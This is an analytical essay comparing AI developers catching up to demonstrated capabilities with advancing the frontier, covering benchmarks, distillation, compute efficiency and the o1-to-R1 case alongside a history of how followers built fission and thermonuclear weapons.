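# Catching up to known AI capabilities versus advancing the frontier

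## What it means to reproduce a capability and to exceed one

In artificial intelligence, catching up means reaching a level of capability that another developer has already demonstrated, while advancing the frontier means reaching a level that no developer has reached before. The frontier is the highest level of a capability that any AI system has reached by a given date, whether or not its maker has released the system. The developer at the frontier of a capability is the leader, and developers working towards a level already reached are followers. The same company can lead in software engineering, for example, and follow in image recognition. Arguments about how fast AI spreads, who can misuse it and how rival states will behave often depend on whether developers are catching up or advancing the frontier. The same distinction applies to nuclear weapons, where some states that copied the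 fission bomb never built a thermonuclear one.

### From training to weights

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts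 tasks and the algorithm rewards good attempts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The usual measure of a training effort's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to OpenAI's on some tests. Models also use compute when they answer. Many recent gains have come from letting a model work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, so the same trained model can show more or less ability depending on how much compute the user pays for.

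Training a model produces a very large file of weights. A developer can keep that file private and sell access to the model over the internet, or publish it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and at Z.AI, which develops such models. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code. A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but cannot undo publication.

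### Putting a number on capability

We can say that one system matches another only after testing both. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as graduate-level science questions or faults to repair in real software. Each benchmark is informative for only a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most saturate within months or a few years, after which every good model scores near the top. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do very well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is clearly the stronger model. A very hard test can't distinguish weak models from middling ones, because both score zero.

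Their remedy was to put models and benchmarks on one scale, and it underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how sharply the score rises as C passes D. A statistical fit then finds the values of C, D and α that best account for all the published scores. If model A took tests 1 and 2 while model B took tests 2 and 3, the shared test links them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines all other values on that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current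 version draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It counts each model's best result across its settings.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 150 on the scale should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A model eight points lower should score about 33% and 43%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points in the first months of 2026, equal to about four months of progress. The same gap can therefore look large or modest depending on which test someone quotes.

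The other widely used index is simpler. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth a quarter of the total. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, gives the breakdown for Mistral Large 4, a French model: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which average to 26.0. Artificial Analysis replaces its tests from time to time, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Raschka therefore dates every score and keeps scores from different versions of the index separate.

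Both indices compress a model's profile into one number, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. When they compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. This matters here because a follower could match the leader on an index and still trail in the one capability that worries a government, or match it in that capability and trail on the index. The indices also leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. In May 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, an internal OpenAI model that the public could not access refuted a well-known conjecture in geometry. Published scores therefore give only a lower bound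 on the frontier.

### Obtaining, reproducing and exceeding

Journalists who report that a company or country "has" a capability can mean different things. The company or country may simply have obtained the capability from its developer, by downloading published weights, stealing private ones or paying for access. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next generation of Apple's own foundation models would be based on Gemini, which Apple had judged the most capable foundation available. They didn't say in the announcement whether Apple could have built an equally capable model. But Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and still chose to buy, which suggests that a capability can be expensive or slow for even a rich company to rebuild after another has demonstrated it.

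How someone obtained a capability matters afterwards. A customer who pays for access depends on a seller who can watch the use, restrict it or end it. Someone who holds the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. What neither has is the means to make the model again. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness on the whole, concede that weights alone do not let outsiders repeat the training without the data and the code. A government that stole the best model in the world tomorrow would hold a frontier capability and might be no nearer to training its successor. (It would have a very good assistant for the attempt, which is worth something.)

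Reproducing a capability means building a system that performs at the same level. The follower need not use the leader's method or even know what it was. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly push the state of the art forward, because it needs a teacher that already exists.

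Exceeding a capability means building a system that does better than any before it. Epoch AI's essay on followers with little compute considers several ways for them to get more from what they have, and finds that only faster innovation of their own, in algorithms or data, offers a chance of overtaking the leaders. Replicating the leaders' ideas and borrowing from their models mainly help a follower keep up. However, the essay adds that a lab that has caught up is better placed to leapfrog the leaders later.

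### Novelty and difficulty

The fact that nobody has done something does not mean it is hard. Recent mathematics shows how much novelty and difficulty can differ.

About 60 years ago, the mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. He defined a score for such sets and guessed that its maximum would approach one as the numbers grew large. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who had proved a related Erdős conjecture in 2022, tried to prove this one and got stuck. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that in April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and got a proof from a single prompt. The model had used a formula that was familiar in neighbouring fields but that nobody had thought to apply here. The mathematician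 Terence Tao said the problem "was maybe easier than expected" and that earlier attempts had all made the same slight wrong turn at the start. The proof was poorly written, and experts had to work out its central idea. But no one had to train a new model, because a commercially available one could already solve the problem and nobody had asked it to. The problem was easy for someone with access to GPT-5.4 Pro, but that model had been expensive to build.

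Many other open problems were not solved so easily. Tao had already warned, as The Decoder reported, that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones had never had a serious attempt. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of the problems, picked out those that looked hardest and most interesting, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. It also reports that 17 had been solved by October 29, counting larger budgets and other people's efforts. An observer who knew only that all 68 were unsolved in August could have inferred very little about what each would cost to solve.

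Computer security provides an example of the converse case, a capability that someone has demonstrated but others still find hard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Other developers took longer. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, the strongest open-weight model it had tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June. On AISI's narrower security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that preceded the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

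The demonstration became public for everyone at the same time, but the work left to reproduce it differed greatly between developers. How difficult that work is depends on a developer's compute, staff and starting model. The near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI probably wasn't the result of imitation. A large training run takes months, so OpenAI must have been well on its way before Mythos Preview appeared. A developer that reaches a level second has caught up even if it copied nothing, so a short gap between two announcements is weak evidence that the capability was easy to reproduce.

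### Proliferation, misuse and strategic stability

The comparison between catching up and advancing the frontier matters for proliferation, misuse and strategic stability. Proliferation concerns how many actors hold a given capability, whether they built it or obtained it. Misuse concerns the harm they do with it. Strategic stability concerns whether rivals, especially states, feel tempted to strike first or to race.

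There is no reason to expect the same answer for proliferation, misuse and strategic stability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that as developers learn to use compute more efficiently, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and any given budget buys a higher level (the performance effect). Proliferation is the number of actors who have reached a fixed level, so the access effect changes it directly. Misuse also depends on that number, but it depends too on what those actors want and what defenders have by then, and the defenders may be using newer models than the attackers. Strategic stability depends mostly on relative position, and the number of actors with a capability may reveal little about that. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation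 of Dangerous Capabilities*, note that a small advantage can bring outsized rewards in zero-sum contests, and give chess and trading as examples. Whether military rivalry works that way is uncertain. Rivals also act on what they expect the other side to have next year, which may be a capability that nobody has yet demonstrated.

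## Fission and thermonuclear weapons: what the record of followers shows

Arguments about how AI will spread often draw on the history of nuclear weapons, because five countries built two generations of them between 1945 and 1968 and their test dates can be compared. A fission (atomic) bomb releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join together, and releases far more energy. A country therefore needs a working fission bomb before it can test a thermonuclear one. A boosted fission bomb is an intermediate design that gets extra yield from fusion but is still mainly a fission weapon.

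The dates when states built fission and thermonuclear weapons don't fit very well with the idea that copying is easy and going further is hard, in AI as in weapons. People infer this because some of the states that copied the fission weapon never built a thermonuclear one.

### Dates and intervals

Pierre Billaud directed the laboratory at Limeil where France designed its weapons. His 2008 history, written with Venance Journé, lists the tests of all five countries. Some of its dates differ from those in OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, and in Zhang (2024), *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*.

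| Country | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US | Months between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | 1 November 1952 | – | 88 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 12 August 1953 (boosted) | 0.8 | 47 |
| | | | or November 1955 | about 3 | about 75 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 15 May 1957 (disappointing yield) | 4.5 | 55 |
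| | | | or 8 November 1957 | 5.0 | 61 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 | 102 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 28 December 1966 (reduced yield) | 14.2 | 26 |
| | | | or 17 June 1967 | 14.6 | 32 |

Three countries have two dates because sources disagree about what counts as a first thermonuclear test. Billaud counts the Soviet test of August 1953, but OSTI classes it as boosted fission and dates the first "true" Soviet thermonuclear explosion to November 1955. For Britain, Billaud counts the test of May 1957, while OSTI considers the November 1957 test the first full success.

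Western writers usually date China's first hydrogen bomb to June 1967, when an aircraft dropped a bomb with a yield of 3.3 megatons (3.3 million tons of TNT). Zhang, a Harvard physicist who worked from Chinese memoirs, biographies and blogs, prefers December 1966, when China exploded a device on a tower with a deliberately limited yield of 122 kilotons. Many Chinese experts argue that this device had the principle, materials and configuration of a hydrogen bomb and lacked only the size. Both dates are defensible, but early in 1965 the Chinese ministry in charge had defined a hydrogen bomb as one that yielded more than a megaton, and the December device fell well short of that.

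The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from fission to thermonuclear weapons faster than the United States had, whichever dates one picks. They were also closer behind the United States on thermonuclear weapons than on fission weapons. France took longer than the United States to make the move and fell further behind it. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, but a thermonuclear bomb more than a year after China.

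### China

In a 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union promised China a prototype fission bomb and technical papers, but in June 1959 it wrote that it would not send them. Liu Jie, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, suspected that a hydrogen bomb worked on an entirely different principle from a fission bomb. According to Zhang, Liu asked the leader of the visiting Soviet experts about this and got no satisfactory answer. Liu concluded that the theory would take a long time to work out and that China could not wait for its first fission test before starting on it.

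The weapon designers were busy with the fission bomb, so in December 1960 the Institute of Atomic Energy set up a separate theory group for the hydrogen bomb. Yu Min, now known in China as the father of its hydrogen bomb, joined a month later, and the group grew to nearly 40 people. For four years they studied the physics and made preliminary guesses about the hydrogen bomb's overall structure. The ministry merged them with the weapon designers in January 1965, three months after the fission test. China's famous 26 months therefore followed nearly four years of theoretical work.

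Some of the designers had meanwhile started on the hydrogen bomb themselves, using a Soviet model of a boosted fission bomb. Nobody has established how they got it, and some of its data were missing. After about a year they decided that the design could not lead to a hydrogen bomb, though they returned to it in 1965 because they had a deadline and no better option. According to some accounts, the institute's director also met Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, in East Germany in 1959. Zhang accepts that Fuchs may have influenced another idea that the Chinese tried, but calculations showed that it would not work either. The foreign design knowledge China had therefore seems mostly to have led its designers in the wrong direction.

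Chinese researchers also looked for hints in print. The public could not read foreign newspapers in China at the time, so a team got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library, and reportedly read them all. The only relevant sentence they found attributed the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of the American physicist Edward Teller but did not describe the idea. This is an unusually clear case of followers who knew that something was possible but very little else about it.

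In February 1965 China's government set 1968 as the target for testing a thermonuclear bomb. The minister said this would make China the fastest country to go from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear one. By July every approach had failed, and the programme's leaders settled for a bigger boosted bomb as an interim step. In late September Yu and more than 50 others went to Shanghai to work on the boosted bomb. They ran a computer around the clock for nearly 100 days, checking its results by hand because it was unreliable.

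Yu thought optimising the boosted bomb would not solve the real problem. While lecturing his younger colleagues on the theory, he worked out why the design fell short. Then a programmer entered a wrong number and got a yield of three megatons. The group celebrated until Yu and others found the mistake, but they learned from it which quantity mattered most. On 1 November they ran Yu's new model, and it gave the result he had predicted. Memoirs of this kind tend to embellish, though more than one participant remembered the programmer's error.

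In December the deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, made Yu's scheme the main line of work and kept the boosted bomb as a backup. The tower test came less than 14 months after the calculation in Shanghai. Early in 1967 one of the programme's leaders guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year, so the Chinese brought their full-size test forward from October to beat the French.

### France and Britain

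France had much of the information that the Chinese had looked for in old newspapers. Billaud recalls that he and his colleagues knew that the hydrogen bomb worked, knew what fuel it used and understood the reactions. They also had powerful American computers and a rough idea of the size, weight and yield of the weapons at NATO bases in Europe, but they could not work out what to do with any of this.

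They also had little official support. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research because the war in Algeria was expensive and the weapons it had ordered needed only fission. President Charles de Gaulle accepted this, and in 1962 he was fairly relaxed about a possible test date of 1970. He grew impatient when he realised that China might develop a thermonuclear weapon first, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968 at the latest. Billaud would not promise quick results, and soon lost his post at Limeil.

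In early April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer there, discovered the principle that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in the United States in January 1951. He wrote a brief paper about it, but very little happened at first. Luc Dagens, who led the theorists working on fusion, told Billaud that the design must work, then carried on with two designs of his own. Billaud admits that he also reacted badly, because the design looked so unconventional. It was not until a meeting in September that the scientists involved put Carayol's design on the list of tests for the following summer, alongside Dagens's two.

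Help then came from abroad when Sir William Cook, who had run Britain's thermonuclear research in the 1950s, approached the French military attaché in London. Billaud credits a tip from this foreign source with confirming that the French were on the right path and hastening their success in August 1968. Carayol had already had the idea, so France learned which of its own ideas to back. That knowledge can save a follower years when each test is slow and expensive. Billaud is not a neutral witness, since he lost his job in the affair and claims part of the credit for the solution, but he is unlikely to have invented his own failure to recognise it.

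Winston Churchill and a few ministers decided in June 1954 that Britain should build a hydrogen bomb, because Churchill thought the country would lose its influence as a world power without one. William Cook took charge of the work that September. In *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, Norris (1992) notes that the United States had let British aircraft sample the clouds from its thermonuclear tests in the spring of 1954, and suggests that the fallout may have held clues to the weapons' design. That suggestion is an inference, because the British files were still closed when he wrote.

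The first British thermonuclear test series, in May and June 1957, was disappointing. After the third test Cook told the commander of the task force, "We haven't got it quite right", and that they would have to start again, if possible before an international ban on testing. The second of the three bombs was probably a large fission weapon, which the British had prepared in case the thermonuclear ones failed. Norris and the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* both argued this. In November a revised bomb yielded 1.8 megatons, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

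Britain had already claimed success in May. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* attributes the claim of a megaton-range yield to a rush to celebrate unconfirmed results and finds no planned deception, but the government withheld the real figure until 1993. Anyone relying on official statements would have dated Britain's success six months too early.

### States that stopped at fission

India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built fission weapons. According to OSTI, India first tested one in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. India also announced a thermonuclear test in 1998, but foreign analysts doubted that the device had worked as intended, and a senior scientist from the Indian programme later agreed. North Korea announced hydrogen bomb tests in 2016 and 2017. Most outside experts dismissed the first claim. The 2017 explosion was far bigger and may well have been thermonuclear,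 although outsiders find it hard to tell a thermonuclear device from a large boosted fission device when the test is underground. Neither Pakistan nor South Africa has tested a thermonuclear weapon.

The number of states that stopped at fission weapons is a poor measure of how hard it is to build a hydrogen bomb unless one also knows how many tried. No public evidence shows that Pakistan or South Africa made a serious attempt and failed. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, describes South Africa's programme as small, covert and to some extent willing to take short cuts, which doesn't look like the first stage of a hydrogen bomb project. France would also have looked like a country that had stopped at fission between 1960 and 1966, when the main obstacle was that its ministry had other priorities.

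### Separating novelty from difficulty

Building a thermonuclear bomb advanced the frontier in 1952. The physics was the same in 1967, but by then building one was catching up, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all done it. For France and India, both the fission bomb and the thermonuclear bomb were therefore cases of catching up. Comparing their work on the two weapons may show that one is harder to build than the other, but it doesn't show how hard it is to be first.

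For that it makes more sense to compare countries that built the same weapon. The intervals between tests are a bad guide here, since they include years in which a country was hardly trying. Counting from the political decision is fairer, though still rough:

- **United States:** 33 months, from President Truman's announcement in January 1950 (which ended a dispute over whether to build the bomb at all) to the test of November 1952.
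- **Britain:** 41 months, from the ministers' decision in June 1954 to the successful test of November 1957.
- **China:** 23 months, from the setting of the target in February 1965 to the tower test, or 28 to the full-size one.
- **France:** 31 months, from de Gaulle's demand in January 1966 to the test of August 1968.

In these four countries, the gap from a fission weapon to a thermonuclear one ranges from 26 to 102 months. Counted from the decision to build the thermonuclear weapon, the range is only 23 to 41 months, and the country that went first was not the slowest. The starting dates are debatable, because Chinese theorists had been at work since 1960 and the French Defence Ministry never really accepted de Gaulle's view. Still, knowing that a thermonuclear weapon was possible seems to have saved the followers surprisingly little time.

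Followers saved time once they had the central idea. The Americans needed about 22 months to get from Teller and Ulam's idea to a test. The Chinese needed 14 and the French fewer than 17, although the French did not pursue the idea for the first five. The followers' delays came from finding the idea and, in France, from being slow to believe it. Someone could have spared them most of that delay by passing on a few sentences.

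OSTI says that there was no secret theory behind the fission bomb, and that the main difficulties were producing the uranium or plutonium and engineering the weapon. A short explanation of the idea would not have helped followers much. Anyone applying the nuclear comparison to an AI capability should probably first ask whether followers lack an idea or lack practice, because ideas can leak quickly.

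### Copying as partial reinvention

The United States took about three years to produce a fission bomb in its wartime Manhattan Project. Every later programme seems to have taken longer, even though such a bomb was already known to work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain and France about five each, and China about nine.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer an explanation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice or from one another and don't write down. If building a bomb depends on such skill, a country that obtains the drawings still has to develop the skill itself, so its copying is partly reinvention.

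Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that would design the bomb, because the work would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Some of the surprises came from gaps in nuclear physics, but many were practical matters of engineering and metallurgy that no one had thought of as problems.

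The attempts to copy are better evidence. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team set out to reproduce it. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number, and recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. OSTI estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two.

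Britain was even better placed, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American work. In 1944, planners expected an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the British could not keep to their plan of making an exact copy of the American bomb and changed the design twice.

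Later programmes could buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. Iraq bought a great deal of it, along with relevant computer programs, and searched the scientific literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb after about 15 years, when war and then inspectors ended the effort in 1991. Two reasons for the failure were a shortage of skilled people and an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to make it work.

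MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, and they regarded a prediction as pretty good if the real yield came within 25% of it. But they insisted that the programs could not replace experienced judgement. This was convenient for them, because a laboratory that depends on experience has a good argument against a ban on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise the problem and reply that the minority of designers who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement.

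The early failures at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed. But Livermore had decided to try new materials rather than copy Los Alamos, so the failures are as much evidence of the difficulty of doing something new as of missing skill.

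There is also good evidence on the other side, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. The Soviet Union, France and China succeeded without long contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. The long schedules also reflect more than the difficulty of design, since each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, usually with less money than the Americans had spent. Three of the four followers then moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that tacit knowledge may matter less for the hydrogen bomb than for the fission bomb.

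From this they conclude that the world could in an important sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because if the designers retired and trained no successors, a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The history better supports a more modest claim by Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, that a lack of such knowledge won't stop a determined state but will make its programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. Dennis doubts, for instance, that Libya could have used the complete weapons factory that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised it, because it is unclear who in Libya would have had the skill to run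 it.

Dennis adds that skill does not stay tacit forever. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers then built the procedure into a machine, so a biologist today needs some training on the machine but no contact with the method's inventors.

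## Why a demonstrated capability gets cheaper to reproduce

A follower in AI usually needs less computation, less money and less trial and error than the leader did. Part of the saving comes from information, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. The follower knows that the capability exists, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can sometimes hire someone who worked on it. The rest comes from cheaper chips, better algorithms and training data produced by stronger models. The leader also benefits from most of these, which limits how much they help the follower close the gap.

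### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it kept the training method private and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times its estimate for R1. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

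DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek started from V3, a general-purpose model it had already trained, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did setting out the reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then compared the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the whole group:

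A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

An answer's A is its score minus the mean score of the 16 answers, divided by their standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusted the weights in small steps to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Nobody had to write examples of good reasoning for the model to imitate.

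During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made the final R1 by adding thousands of readable examples and several more rounds of training.

It isn't clear how much of this DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers had published the algorithm early in 2024, months before o1-preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that by the middle of that year every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. So DeepSeek probably learned less from OpenAI about what to try than about whether it was worth a large training run.

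R1 also fell somewhat short of o1. Cloutier and colleagues put the initial gap at 12.1 points on a composite of the period's benchmarks, and DeepSeek closed it only with an updated R1 in May 2025. DeepSeek therefore took either four or eight and a half months to catch up, depending on how close the match must be.

Much the same has happened since with agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a newer composite after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key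 benchmarks. That doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, which was only about cyber capabilities. Benchmarks can also overstate how far a follower has caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the composite, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work.

### What a follower can find out

After one lab makes a breakthrough, others may put a lot of effort into repeating it simply because they now know they can. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, and gives reasoning models as an example, since several labs released their own within months of o1. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed. Knowing that something works probably matters most when a company decides how to spend its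 money, because an expensive training run is much easier to approve once a rival's has succeeded.

Knowing where to search helps more. In late 2020, for example, Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. A small academic team knew the broad design, including that a single network went all the way from related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure. They didn't know the exact architecture, how DeepMind had scored errors in training, or its other innovations. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and may have used about half the training compute. The Chinese and French designers of the hydrogen bomb had lacked such an outline.

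A follower that knows only the outline of a method still has a lot to test. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need to run so many experiments if they could just copy what the leaders had found. Even a follower that knew the whole method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

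Published methods can replace some of those experiments, but the leaders now publish much less. As Pilz, Heim and Brown point out, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a working recipe for a reasoning model in its R1 paper, which was available to the leaders as well as to every later developer.

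Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that, because less was being published, efficiency gains spread mainly when employees changed companies. A new hire can pass on tacit knowledge that papers leave out, including which promising ideas failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals such as Mistral AI in France, but they also move to the leading companies, which pay better. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It would be hard to show that followers gain more than they lose from these moves.

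### Training on a stronger model's answers

A follower can also use the leader's model to produce training data. In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, but training on those works too, and people now call both methods distillation.

Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained smaller models on them. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 79.8% for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. From the reported number of exchanges, Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax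 could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its smaller models.

Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers far more than leaders. How much compute it saves is uncertain. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a distilled version of the language model BERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. For a broad range of capabilities in modern models, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind, especially on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Followers probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. A leader can also prevent others from distilling its best model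 by keeping it private.

Estimates of training compute usually count the student's training but not the teacher's. This is reasonable for a follower, since someone else has paid for the teacher. But part of the fall in cost therefore depends on leaders continuing to train expensive models and sell access to them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Better chips and algorithms would make a capability cheaper even if followers learned nothing from the leader. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train the language model GPT-2, and early in 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent $73 to train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

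In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes splits that 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the machine, and 8× from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy's model learned from carefully chosen educational text. Byrnes says he is no expert and the split is a guess, but it is a useful reminder that "algorithmic progress" includes a good deal of work on data.

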